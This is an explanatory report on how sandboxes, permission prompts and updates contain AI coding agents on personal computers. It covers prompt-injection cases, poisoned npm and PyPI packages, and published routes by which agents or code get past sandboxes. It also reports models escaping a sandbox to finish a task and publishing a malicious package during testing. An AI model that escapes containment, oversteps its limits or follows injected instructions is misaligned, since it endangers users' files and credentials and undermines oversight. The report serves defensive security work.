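# Running AI agents' code on a personal computer: what sandboxes and software updates leave exposed

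## What an agent's code can reach on a personal computer

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and ordinary software carries them out. Two of the best known, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, run on the user's laptop or desktop. In one session, such an agent may write and run a script, then download and run other people's software, often with nobody reading any of the code. Code is untrusted if nobody has verified its behaviour, whether the model wrote it or the agent downloaded it. The host is the personal computer itself, including its operating system and the user's files.

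Sandboxes and software updates both limit what untrusted code can do to the host. A sandbox restricts what the code inside it can read, change or contact. Updates remove flaws that the code could use to get past those restrictions. Both depend on large programs that contain further flaws, some unknown and others well known but still present on a given machine. The value of these protections is easier to judge after seeing what an agent's code can do without a sandbox.

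### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle at the centre of Codex. Other agents work in much the same way. The agent program puts the user's request into a prompt and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, which is structured text naming an action, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The program runs the command on the user's machine, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats until the model returns a final answer, and a single request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

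The model only produces text, but the agent program turns some of that text into commands that can change the computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists the likely steps after a user types "fix the failing tests": run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them, and run the tests again. According to the same guide, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

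A personal computer's operating system attaches most permissions to the user's account. Every program the user starts, including an agent, inherits those permissions, and so does every program that those programs start. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, which draws on the experience of the company's red team (staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses), warns that coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as the user. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* concludes that one successful attack on an agent can do as much damage as a break-in to the developer's machine.

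### A failing test and a new package

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a failing test in a JavaScript project. The agent runs the test and sees from the error output that a library is missing. It installs the library with npm, the standard tool for downloading JavaScript packages (bundles of reusable code) from a public registry. The library depends on other packages, which have dependencies of their own, and npm downloads them all.

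A package can include install scripts, which are commands that run during installation, usually to compile a component for the particular machine. npm let every direct and indirect dependency run such scripts, although very few packages need them, as Nesbitt explained in March in *npm's defaults are bad* (2026). GitHub, which runs npm, called them the "single largest code-execution surface in the npm ecosystem" (quoted in The Hacker News, *GitHub to Disable npm Install Scripts by Default*, 2026). So a one-line request from the model could start programs that neither the user nor the model had looked at. In one wave of attacks this year, which hit 639 versions of 323 packages, the scripts stole credentials even from users who cancelled the installation after the script had started (Trent, *From Compromised Package to Cloud Breach*, 2026).

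The default has since changed. GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026) announced in June that npm would run install scripts only for dependencies that the project has put on an allowlist. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced the release in July. Two rival tools, pnpm and Bun, already restricted install scripts this way.

The change closes a large security hole, but only during installation and only for people who have upgraded. An agent that can run any command can also run the command that approves a script. More importantly, the agent installed the library to use it, so when it runs the test again, the library's ordinary code runs with the same permissions the install script would have had.

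The programming language Python has its own package registry, PyPI, and its own ways of starting code automatically. In March 2026 attackers uploaded tampered versions of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to language models. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes first-hand how one of them reached a developer's Mac. The AI code editor Cursor started an add-on whose launcher fetched the newest version of LiteLLM, which the attackers had uploaded minutes earlier. The malware then ran whenever Python started. The developer noticed it only because a programming error made it launch copies of itself until about 11,000 processes had brought the machine to a halt. FutureSearch later counted 47,000 downloads of the tampered versions in 46 minutes.

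### What the script can reach

With no sandbox, the install script in the example can reach roughly what the user can reach:

- Documents, photographs and source code. The script can read, alter or delete them, along with anything on an attached backup drive or in a folder that synchronises with a cloud service.
- Saved passwords and keys. Developers' machines hold many of these outside any password manager: keys for logging in to other computers, access tokens in project files, and credentials in environment variables, which are settings that each program passes on to the programs it starts.
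- Browser sessions. A browser keeps a small file of data for each site where the user has signed in, and whoever copies that data may be able to act as the user on the site without the password.
- The local network. Routers, printers, network drives and other computers in the home or office often accept connections from inside the network that they would refuse from outside.
- Programs that start at login. By adding an entry to a startup list, or a line to a file that runs whenever the user opens a terminal, the script can arrange to run again long after the agent has finished.

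Real malware targets much the same things. On July 11, 2026, a malicious version of the npm package jscrambler appeared with an install script for Windows, macOS and Linux. It collected cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets, browser data and the configuration files of AI coding tools, and it could persist on Windows and macOS, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). The LiteLLM malware stole login keys, cloud credentials and database passwords and installed permanent backdoors, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*.

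Without an administrator's password, the script normally cannot open another user's private files or replace parts of the operating system. Some systems also restrict access to particular folders and password stores. For example, macOS asks the user before a program first opens the Documents folder. This protects less if the user has already given the terminal access, because commands run in the terminal generally get the same access.

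### The kernel and its flaws

The kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files, devices and permissions, enforces these limits. To open a file, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The kernel then checks whether the user's account has the right to that file before granting access. The limits hold only if the kernel checks every request correctly. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, and some mistakes in it can give a program rights that its user never had, up to full control of the machine.

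An attack surface is all the software and connections that untrusted code can interact with. For a script outside any sandbox, that includes hundreds of system calls, the device drivers behind them, the other programs running on the machine and any services it can reach over the network. A sandbox shrinks the attack surface but seldom removes the kernel from it, because many sandboxes rely on the host's kernel to enforce their rules. NVIDIA lists kernel flaws among the risks that remain after its mandatory controls are in place.

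A zero-day is a flaw that has no fix because the software's maintainers don't know about it or have only just learned of it. A known unpatched flaw is one that is already public, or that the maintainers have already fixed, but that is still present on a given machine. If the maintainers publish a fix on Monday and a laptop installs it on Friday, the laptop has a known unpatched flaw for four days, during which anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Most publicly known flaws receive a CVE, an identifier in a public catalogue. Installing updates fixes known unpatched flaws, but it does nothing about a zero-day until somebody finds it and writes a fix. Residual risk is the risk left after the chosen protections are in place.

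Reading the credentials in the jscrambler and LiteLLM cases did not require a kernel vulnerability, because the user's account could already read them. A fully updated computer with no sandbox would have exposed them too.

### Why the code might do harm

The simplest reason is that the model makes a mistake. It may misread the situation and delete the wrong folder, or name a package that does not exist. Aikido's *Agent skills spreading hallucinated npx commands* traces one invented name that spread as people copied agent instructions from project to project without reviewing them. Anyone could have registered the name and published malware under it, but Aikido's researcher registered it first and nobody was harmed.

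Agents can also encounter material that is meant to cause damage, such as the poisoned packages described above or a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text placed where an agent will read it, so that the agent follows it as an instruction. In October 2026 the company Forever Security found one in a customer's Downloads folder, in a file named AGENTS.md, the usual name for a project's standing instructions to coding agents. The text was an instruction to install a package already known to be malicious. David (2026) reports in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that Forever Security stopped the agent on the customer's machine before any code ran, and that the successful hijacks, of both Codex and Claude Code, took place in the company's own tests. This account is more careful than that of Markovic (2026), who wrote in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder*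 that the file tricked Codex into installing malware.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of hostile material. In February, an attacker put a prompt injection in the title of a bug report, and an AI system that sorted such reports followed it. This let the attacker publish a tampered release of Cline, a coding agent. The release installed a second agent on the machine of anyone who updated. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in eight hours.

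A model may also pursue its task past the limits set for it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* acknowledges that Claude models have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, and that more capable models make fewer errors but are better at finding routes nobody thought to forbid. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a worse case from Anthropic's own testing, in which Claude found a document that told developers to install a Python package that did not exist on the public registry. Claude created an email address, registered an account and published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. Fifteen real systems downloaded it in the hour or so before it disappeared.

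Mistakes and attacks can overlap in practice. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes how researchers searched 6,214 company domains for documentation written for AI systems. On 120 sites, they found references to packages or domains that nobody had registered. They registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except report back. The first report came from a Fortune 500 company within an hour, a few dozen more followed, and the records showed that coding agents had carried out installations. The documentation was written in good faith, and the agents followed it. Whether the result is a mistake or an attack depends on who registers the name, which the agent cannot know when it reads the page.

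A sandbox that blocks access to a file of keys does so whether the cause is a confused model, a poisoned package or an overreaching model. Defending by recognising bad intentions is harder. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 runs. Because the request came from the legitimate user, a filter had nothing unusual to detect, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

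The cause of a harmful action still affects how strong the sandbox has to be. A mistaken command usually stops the first time the sandbox blocks it. An attacker's code, or a capable model working to complete its task, may try another way and may look for a flaw in the sandbox itself.

### Approval prompts

The oldest safeguard in coding agents is to show the user each command or file change and wait for permission before going ahead. Claude Code started out this way, and Anthropic's usage data showed that users approved about 93% of the requests. That figure alone proves little, since most of what a coding agent proposes is harmless. But users also paid less attention to each request as they saw more of them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* calls this approval fatigue, and NVIDIA's red team warns of the same habit.

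Even an attentive user sees only part of what will happen. The request in the example would have shown only the command to install a library with a plausible name, not the indirect dependencies or the contents of their install scripts. NVIDIA notes more generally that once a command has started another program, the agent can no longer see or control what that program does. A user who approves the command is in effect approving everything that runs as a result.

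According to Anthropic, experienced users automatically approve an agent's actions about twice as often as new users do, and they interrupt it more often when it goes astray. Automatic approval saves time, but a script can copy a folder of keys before the user can interrupt it. Current versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones without asking the user. Anthropic reports that this review catches about 83% of the cases in which the agent oversteps. The company also put the agent's commands inside a sandbox built on operating system features, so that work within set boundaries no longer needed permission. In its internal use, permission prompts fell by 84%.

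## How operating-system sandboxes restrict an agent's commands

The sandboxes built into Claude Code and Codex restrict the commands an agent runs, while the agent program itself stays outside the sandbox. A sandboxed command works on the user's real files with the user's own tools, not on a copy of the project or inside a simulated computer. The operating system blocks whatever the policy forbids. This policy is a set of rules stating which files the command may read or change and which network addresses it may contact.

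### From proposal to result

In the example of the failing test, the model reads the error message and proposes an npm command to install the missing library. The agent program first compares the text of the command with its permission rules to determine whether it has to ask the user. Then it prepares the sandbox. *Inside the Codex Sandbox* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how one component of Codex detects the operating system, picks the matching sandbox and starts the command inside it.

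The limits have to be in place before any untrusted code runs. In *Implement terminal sandboxing (macOS Seatbelt + Linux Landlock)*, a proposed change to the code editor Zed, Feldman describes one way to ensure this. A small wrapper program starts first, removes all environment variables except an approved set, and applies the sandbox to itself. It then replaces itself with the shell, the program that interprets commands, so the shell never runs without the limits.

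With Codex's default settings, npm fails because the sandbox has no network access. Codex checks the error output for signs of a blocked operation and can ask the user to let the command exceed the sandbox's limits. In Claude Code's sandbox, npm can reach the internet only through a proxy, a relay program that runs outside the sandbox. The proxy holds the connection until the user, or in some modes a reviewing model, decides whether to allow the npm registry's address. After approval, npm downloads the library and writes it into the project folder.

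Suppose the package's install script then tries to write a file that would make the script run at login. The kernel refuses the system call to write it and returns an error such as "Operation not permitted". The agent program adds that error to the model's prompt with the rest of the output.

The shell started npm, and npm started the install script. The limits still apply to the script because each process passes its restrictions on to every process it starts. OpenAI's *Sandbox* lists git, package managers and test runners among the tools that inherit them. The University of Vermont's guide to Claude Code describes the same inheritance in that tool.

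Any process a command starts inherits the command's sandbox restrictions. This is the main advantage over approval prompts and permission rules, which rely on the text of a command before it starts. The sandbox restricts the running process and holds, as Anthropic puts it, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests". However, the restrictions don't extend to a program already running outside the sandbox, even if the command uses that program to carry out an action.

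### Enforcement on macOS and Linux

On macOS, agents use Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex starts each command through Apple's sandbox-exec tool with a profile, a list of rules matching the mode the user selected. The kernel then checks the command's actions against the profile. Codex can change the rules by generating a different profile, without altering any file's permissions.

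On Linux, agents combine several separate features. Bubblewrap is a small program that relies on namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of part of the system. It can give a command a view of the disk in which only the project folder is writable. It can also put the command in a network namespace with no connection to the real network, so the command cannot reach websites.

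Landlock is a kernel feature that lets a process permanently give up access to files outside the folders it lists. With seccomp, the kernel checks each system call against a filter and can reject whole categories, such as the calls that open network connections. A seccomp filter cannot look up file names, so protecting one folder while leaving another open also requires Landlock or bubblewrap.

The combinations of sandboxing tools that agents use change quickly. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) found that Codex used Landlock to restrict file access and seccomp to restrict network access, and Vaughan still described that arrangement in April 2026. Codex now uses bubblewrap with seccomp by default and falls back to Landlock on machines where bubblewrap does not fully work. Claude Code also uses bubblewrap, with an optional seccomp filter that blocks Unix sockets,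 which programs on the same machine use to exchange messages.

Bubblewrap needs permission to create namespaces without administrator rights, which Ubuntu has restricted since version 24.04. Ubuntu restricts these namespaces because they let ordinary programs reach parts of the kernel that only administrators could otherwise use, and attackers have often found flaws there. Anthropic's instructions exempt only bubblewrap from the restriction. OpenAI recommends installing Ubuntu's own bubblewrap package, but also gives a command that lifts the restriction for every program on the machine, which gives up more protection than exempting bubblewrap alone.

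### Enforcement on Windows

Windows has several isolation features, but none of them suits a coding agent well. Wiesen, in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, explains why OpenAI rejected three of them:

- AppContainer isolates an app strongly, but the app must know in advance what it needs to access. A coding agent may start almost any tool.
- Windows Sandbox opens a disposable virtual machine with a fresh desktop. An agent there could not work directly on the user's project and tools, and the Home edition of Windows does not include the feature.
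- Integrity levels are labels that stop a less trusted process from writing to more trusted files. To let the agent write to a project, OpenAI would have had to label the whole folder as low integrity, which would have opened it to every other low-integrity process on the machine.

OpenAI therefore built its own sandbox. In the first version, each command ran with a restricted token, a record Windows uses to determine what a process may do. A write succeeded only if both the user and a special sandbox identity had permission for that folder. This controlled writes well and needed no administrator rights. The network limit was much weaker. It consisted mainly of settings that pointed common tools at a dead address, so any program that ignored the settings could still connect.

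In the current version, Codex creates two extra Windows accounts during setup, which requires an administrator's approval, and adds a firewall rule that blocks all outgoing traffic from one of them. Commands without network permission run under that account. The first version remains available as a fallback. OpenAI's *Windows* lists the usual reasons for using it, including a declined administrator prompt and a company policy that forbids new accounts. The fallback is still a sandbox, but its network limit may not stop hostile code.

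Claude Code has no sandbox for commands that run directly on Windows. In May 2026, Anthropic's documentation described one as planned, but the October version only directs users to WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, has a Windows option based on the integrity labels that OpenAI rejected. Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI* warns that the labels stay on the files after the session ends, and the user has to reset them by hand.

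### Why file limits and network limits need each other

An agent can get around a sandbox that limits only files or only the network. Without network limits, an agent that follows a prompt injection could read the user's login keys and send them to an attacker without changing any file outside the project. Without file limits, the agent could alter a program or startup file that later runs outside the sandbox, where the network is open. Anthropic cites both failures as its reason for enforcing the two limits together.

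The network limit matters because the default policies restrict writing much more than reading. Compilers, package managers and other tools need files from all over the disk, so Claude Code and Codex let commands read almost everything. A script may be able to read the user's saved passwords even when the sandbox is working as intended, and only the network limit stops it from sending them to another computer.

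The file limit also has to cover some files inside the project. A project folder can contain agent settings and git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically at certain points. If a sandboxed command could change these, it might get its own code to run later without a sandbox. Claude Code blocks writes to its own settings files, to git hooks and to several shell startup files, even in folders that are otherwise writable. Codex makes the project's .git, .codex and .agents folders read-only.

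No such list can be complete, because the agent's job is to change code that somebody will run. OpenAI's *Permissions* warns that other tools or users may later run altered scripts and build steps outside the original sandbox. If the agent adds a harmful line to a test and the developer runs that test in an ordinary terminal, the line runs with the developer's full permissions. Reviewing changes before running them reduces this risk.

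### The defaults of three agents

The three companies give new users very different setups, according to their documentation from the second half of 2026. For Claude Code and Gemini CLI, every row after the first describes the sandbox once the user has switched it on.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Gemini CLI (macOS profile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox at first start | Off | On | Off |
| What commands may read | The whole computer, including credential files | Almost the whole computer | Most files |
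| Where commands may write | The working folder, folders the user adds and a temporary folder | The working folder and temporary folders | The project folder |
| Network | No addresses at first; each new one needs approval | Off | Open |
| If the sandbox cannot start | Commands run without it | Codex refuses commands whose policy it cannot enforce | Not stated |

The first row of the table probably matters most, since many people never change the defaults. A new Claude Code user relies on permission rules and the reviewing model, both of which are meant to assess actions before they happen. A new Codex user also has limits that still apply when that assessment is wrong. Codex can start with tighter restrictions than those shown in the table, because it recommends read-only mode in folders without version control, where bad edits are harder to undo.

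On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox needs two packages, bubblewrap and socat. If either is missing, Claude Code by default runs the agent's commands without a sandbox, even if the user has switched the sandbox on. The failIfUnavailable setting makes it exit instead. If Codex finds no installed copy of bubblewrap, it shows a warning and tries its bundled copy.

Gemini CLI's default macOS profile limits writes but allows broad reads and open network access, which is the first weakness described above. It would prevent a model from deleting the user's photographs by mistake, but it would not stop an install script like the one in the jscrambler package from reading credentials and sending them away. Google also offers container-based sandboxes and stricter profiles that limit reads or route traffic through a proxy. It describes a separate sandbox for individual tools but doesn't say whether it is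 on by default.

Many individual users have had to leave Gemini CLI. Google (2026) announced in May that the tool would stop serving people on the free, Pro and Ultra plans from June 18, while companies with a licence and users with paid API keys would keep access. Its successor is Antigravity CLI. The settings list in Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* shows both sandbox mode and access to files outside the working folder turned off.

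### What a per-command sandbox leaves out

A sandbox around shell commands does not cover everything an agent does. Claude Code's built-in tools for reading and editing files and for fetching web pages run inside the agent program, on the host. Permission rules apply to these tools, but the sandbox does not. If a user blocks sandboxed commands from reading a folder of keys, the built-in Read tool can still read the keys unless a permission rule blocks that too.

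MCP servers and hooks also run with the user's full access. MCP servers are programs that connect an agent to other services, such as a database or an issue tracker, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. Hooks are commands the user has set to run automatically at certain moments, for instance to tidy the formatting after each edit. When the agent operates the screen and opens apps, it uses the user's real desktop.

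Codex has similar gaps. OpenAI says its command policy does not govern, among other things, MCP servers, app connectors, browser control and approved exceptions. Zed also applies its sandbox only to the agent's terminal and fetch tools.

Some shell commands also run outside the sandbox. Docker, a program for running containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox, so users who need it have to exempt it. An exempted command has no file or network limits. Anthropic warns that if the exemption covers a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox.

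Claude may also retry a failed command without the sandbox. In manual mode the user has to approve the retry, and in auto mode the reviewing model decides. In the mode that bypasses permissions, the retry goes ahead without approval. If a user once set a permission rule allowing every use of a download tool, thinking only of sandboxed commands, that rule also approves the tool's retries outside the sandbox. A strict mode turns off these retries.

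For these reasons, Anthropic does not consider the command sandbox sufficient for fully unattended work. Its alternative is to isolate the whole agent, including its file tools, MCP servers and hooks. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which is still in beta, does this by applying the same Seatbelt or bubblewrap limits to the entire process. The agent then needs write access to its own settings folder, so the user has to protect the sensitive files there separately. Otherwise, one session could plant a hook that runs without limits in the next session. Containers and virtual machines can also isolate the whole agent.

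### Fewer prompts, and few users

The 84% fall in permission prompts at Anthropic measures only how often the agent interrupted its users. An agent that never asked for permission would eliminate the prompts without protecting anyone. Anthropic's announcement contains no information on how many attacks or mistakes the sandbox stopped, how many employees took part, or what they were working on.

The reduction in prompts could still improve safety indirectly. About 16 of every 100 prompts remain, and if the sandbox removes the routine ones, a larger share of the rest should concern actions that cross a boundary. That might ease approval fatigue, but the figure does not measure fatigue.

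Most coding-agent users in one survey were not using a sandbox. Prasakis (2026), in *SideKernel*, surveyed 80 people to prepare for building a new sandbox for Macs. Of the 68 who used coding agents, 26 (38.2%) were using a sandbox, 7 (10.3%) had stopped using one and 35 (51.5%) had never used one.

Of the people who had never used a sandbox, 60% had never considered it, and 25.7% thought the security benefit was not worth the effort in their case. Among the 33 current and former users, eight had trouble with networking, such as reaching a program on their own machine, eight disliked having to set up their tools and logins again, and seven found it hard or slow to share files with the sandbox. Nine of the 26 current users reported no significant difficulties.

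These numbers are a rough guide. Prasakis recruited through a professional network, a startup community in Zurich and student forums at Georgia Tech, and describes the results as anecdotal. Even if the 68 respondents had been a random sample, the 38.2% figure would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. One third of the respondents worked in security and most of the rest were engineers, so sandbox use among ordinary users may well be lower.

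The survey may also undercount the people who have some protection from a sandbox. Twenty-six respondents used Codex, which applies a sandbox by default, and some of them may not have counted it. The survey would still be a fair measure of how many people deliberately chose to use a sandbox.

### What these sandboxes trust

A sandbox of this kind protects the host only if its policy is correct, because the operating system enforces whatever rules it receives. Claude Code, for example, comes with no general list of credential files to hide from commands, so it hides only the ones the user names. If a user allows writes to a folder from which the system starts programs, a command can replace one of those programs, and the replacement runs the next time somebody starts it. On Windows, Codex warns about folders that every account can write to, because its sandbox cannot fully protect them.

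The software that turns settings into a policy can also have bugs. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a setting in a project's files could re-enable retries outside the sandbox after the user had turned them off. A user who downloaded an unfamiliar project could have lost this protection without noticing.

The same settings can have different effects on different operating systems. Anthropic's sandbox runtime, for example, blocks writes to git hooks. On macOS it checks each write as it happens, so the rule also covers projects that the agent creates during the session. On Linux it builds its list of protected files once, at launch, so the list leaves out projects created later.

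These sandboxes also depend on the host's kernel being secure. Prasakis groups Seatbelt, Landlock and bubblewrap as tools that share the host's kernel, unlike virtual machines, which have their own. Blocking a folder or a website leaves most system calls available, because even a harmless program needs many of them. Seccomp can block more of these calls, but a filter that is too strict will break the compilers and package managers an agent needs.

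Even a perfectly written policy will not stop code that exploits a kernel flaw through a permitted system call. An overdue kernel update is therefore a weakness in the sandbox.

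## How trusted programs outside the sandbox weaken it

Untrusted code can affect the host without exploiting the kernel or breaking any sandbox rule. An agent may write in the project folder, and many programs outside the sandbox read that folder and act on its contents. A code editor loads the project's settings, a version-control tool such as git scans the files, and a background service may build or run the project. If something the agent wrote makes one of these programs run a command, the command runs with the user's full permissions.

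The handoff problem is that the sandbox restricts the process that writes a file, but not the program that later acts on it. Developers can't simply avoid such handoffs, because project files have long contained the instructions for building, testing and checking software. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel point out in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that this arrangement rested on the assumption that people wrote those files and reviewed them in the usual way. An agent can now write them too, possibly because of a prompt injection.

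### When the agent program is the outside program

Claude Code's sandboxed commands and its unsandboxed file tools work on the same project folder under different rules. GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026) describes a flaw that resulted. A sandboxed command could create a symbolic link, an entry in a folder that points to a location elsewhere on the disk. When Claude Code later wrote a file through that link, it placed the file outside the project without asking the user for permission. Neither the command nor the agent program could have done this alone. NIST's *CVE-2026-39861 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists versions before 2.1.64 as affected.

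Claude Code later needed a fix for another flaw with much the same result. On macOS, code inside the sandbox could redirect an edit by the agent's file tool to a file outside the project. The flaw, CVE-2026-88968, affected versions below 2.1.251, according to *Claude Code below 2.1.251 let code in its Bash sandbox...* (rulestack, 2026). Fixing it required updating Claude Code, so a user who installed every macOS update but kept an old version of the agent remained exposed.

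Version 2.1.251 came out on August 28, 2026, according to *Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026). Rulestack's post about the flaw appeared about eleven weeks later, on November 12, so people who install new versions as they appear had the fix well before they could have read the post. People who wait for a warning before updating may never get one. Anthropic fixed a flaw in the network sandbox in March without assigning a CVE or mentioning it in the release notes, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*.

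The general defence against misleading links is to work out where a path really leads before deciding whether to allow it, a rule Anthropic gives in its account of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. On October 30, Claude Code also gained a stricter option. According to Anthropic's release notes, it stops the file-writing tools from writing outside the working folders, whatever permission mode the user has chosen. With this option on, the agent can't change a settings file in the user's home folder, for example, even if the user wants it to.

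When Anthropic introduced the sandbox, it wrote that "even a successful prompt injection is fully isolated". The company now warns in its documentation that isolation reduces the impact of a breach but does not eliminate the risk, and that an agent with a writable project folder can still modify the code there.

### Seven findings in four products

Pillar Security spent several months testing the code editors Cursor and Google's Antigravity, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Cohen and colleagues at the company published seven findings in July 2026 and traced them to four general causes. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run, load or treat as safe.

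| Cause | Products | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A policy that lists what is forbidden | Antigravity | Google lowered the severity; no patch |
| Project settings that act as code | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | Cursor fixed all three; Google lowered the severity of the fourth; no patch |
| Commands trusted by name | Codex | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 |
| Powerful local services | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | Fix available |

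Pillar sells a product that monitors these handoffs on developers' computers and gains if customers believe that other defences miss them, so its prediction that "there will be thousands more to come" deserves some caution. The findings have better support. Cursor issued fixes, including one for CVE-2026-48124, OpenAI paid a reward for a high-severity bug, and Google accepted both Antigravity reports as valid. But Pillar found the flaws through its own research, so the seven published findings don't show how often attackers use this kind of weakness.

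### Policies that list what is forbidden

Antigravity's macOS sandbox blocked only the operations on a list. Such a list has to include every dangerous service the operating system offers, every way it provides to start a program, and harmful combinations of features that look harmless separately. Cohen and colleagues argue that agents make omissions more dangerous, because a model can adapt and try again when one approach fails.

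The defence against this is to block everything by default except what is on an allowlist. If the policy's writers forget a feature, it doesn't work and the user sees an error message. If the policy instead allows everything except what is on a blocklist, a forgotten feature stays open and may go unnoticed until someone misuses it.

The inconvenience falls mostly on the person setting up the sandbox. For example, Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which can enclose the whole agent, blocks network access and almost all file writes until the user configures it. The user has to allow the project folder, the agent's own settings, a folder for temporary files, and the internet addresses needed for the model and for signing in. On Linux, the folders must exist before the first launch or the permission has no effect. Without a settings file, the runtime still starts with its default blocks in place, so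 the agent may start normally and then fail at its work.

Claude Code and Codex limit writing to an allowlist but allow most reading, so users don't have to list every file a compiler might need.

### Project settings that act as code

Four of the seven findings involved files that look like settings but can make a program run. Code editors and agents often let a project specify commands to run when someone opens it or a session begins. Version-control settings can name helper programs, and a Python project can contain its own copy of the program that runs Python code. An agent with ordinary write access to the project may be able to change any of these.

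Claude Code had a flaw of this kind in February. Its Linux sandbox protected a project settings file only if the file already existed when the session started. Otherwise, malicious code inside the sandbox could create the file and add commands that would run with the user's permissions the next time Claude Code started, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026). Automatic updates delivered the fix, but people who update by hand had to install it themselves.

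A project that the user has just downloaded can also contain dangerous settings. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had agreed to anything. In the simplest case, Claude Code read the project's settings at startup, before asking whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it now waits for the answer before it reads or runs anything of this sort.

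A trust prompt covers the project as it stood when the user answered, so it doesn't protect against a settings file that the agent writes an hour later. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend a separate approval whenever an agent creates or changes something that can start a program outside the sandbox. They also recommend running helper programs under the agent's own restrictions where possible, which would limit the damage even if the user approved a bad change.

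More approval requests would add to approval fatigue. Many would be legitimate, since coding agents routinely set up tests and automatic formatting. Blocking changes to the files avoids the prompts but prevents some useful work. For instance, Anthropic's sandbox runtime blocks changes to a project's git configuration unless the user lifts the restriction, but some everyday git commands need to make such changes.

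Anthropic has made a similar tradeoff with skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that Claude can load for particular tasks. According to Anthropic, since November 6, Claude Code with the sandbox on no longer loads skills from one of a project's subfolders unless the user starts a session in that subfolder or moves to it. In a large project, users may have to change folders to get a skill that used to load automatically.

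### Commands trusted by name

To reduce interruptions, many agents skip the approval prompt for commands that only read information. Codex treated one git command as safe because of its name, although certain options could let it change files. Techzine reported that OpenAI fixed this. A command's effect depends on its options, the folder it runs in and any settings that apply there, so an agent can't tell from the name alone what the command will do.

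Even a check that parses the whole command line can get it wrong. In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-24887* (2026) described an error in how Claude Code parsed a file-searching command, which let untrusted commands run without the usual confirmation prompt. An attacker first had to get text into the material Claude was reading. SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic's Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) mentions a similar flaw, GuardFall, in 10 of 11 open-source agents, whose filters interpreted commands differently from the shell that ran them.

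Rules that forbid a command have the same weakness. To test a Claude Code rule against pushing code to a remote repository, Rulestack wrote the push command in 14 ways. The rule stopped eight, and five of the other six reached the repository. This was a small test of one rule, but a user who wrote the rule would probably have expected it to stop all 14.

A better policy is to check the complete command, including its options, the folder it runs in and its possible side effects. Anthropic has been moving toward this one command at a time. In November, Claude Code began asking for permission before running a command that locates programs if the command had unusual options. A few days later, it began applying its usual path checks to copy and move commands even when they give the program's full location instead of just its name.

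This work takes time because every common tool has its own options, and new versions add more. If the agent program does not recognise an option, it has to ask the user or allow the command without knowing whether it is safe. Asking is safer, but it brings back prompts for commands that are nearly always harmless. It therefore makes sense to keep approved commands inside the sandbox too, so that a mistake in the check does not automatically give them full access.

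### Powerful local services

Some programs run in the background and carry out requests from other programs on the same computer. Docker includes a background service with extensive privileges. In Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI, a sandboxed agent could have this service do things that the sandbox prevented the agent from doing directly.

Cohen and colleagues list other programs on developers' machines that could provide a similar route, including build services, device emulators, local databases and command-line tools for cloud accounts. A database that holds test data and cannot access other files poses much less risk than a service that can start programs with access to the whole disk.

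The defence is to block access to local services by default and allow only those the task needs. The services should also check who is contacting them. Anthropic advises developers to treat connections from the same machine as cautiously as requests from the internet, since a local connection may come from code the user never agreed to run.

Projects that use containers for their tests need an exception to the sandbox, and an exception for Docker's main service can undo much of the sandbox's protection. Giving the agent a separate service is safer. Docker Sandboxes, for example, runs a Docker service for the agent inside a small virtual machine, so the agent can run containers without contacting the host's Docker service, but the user has to install and maintain another product.

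### Google and the meaning of "hard to exploit"

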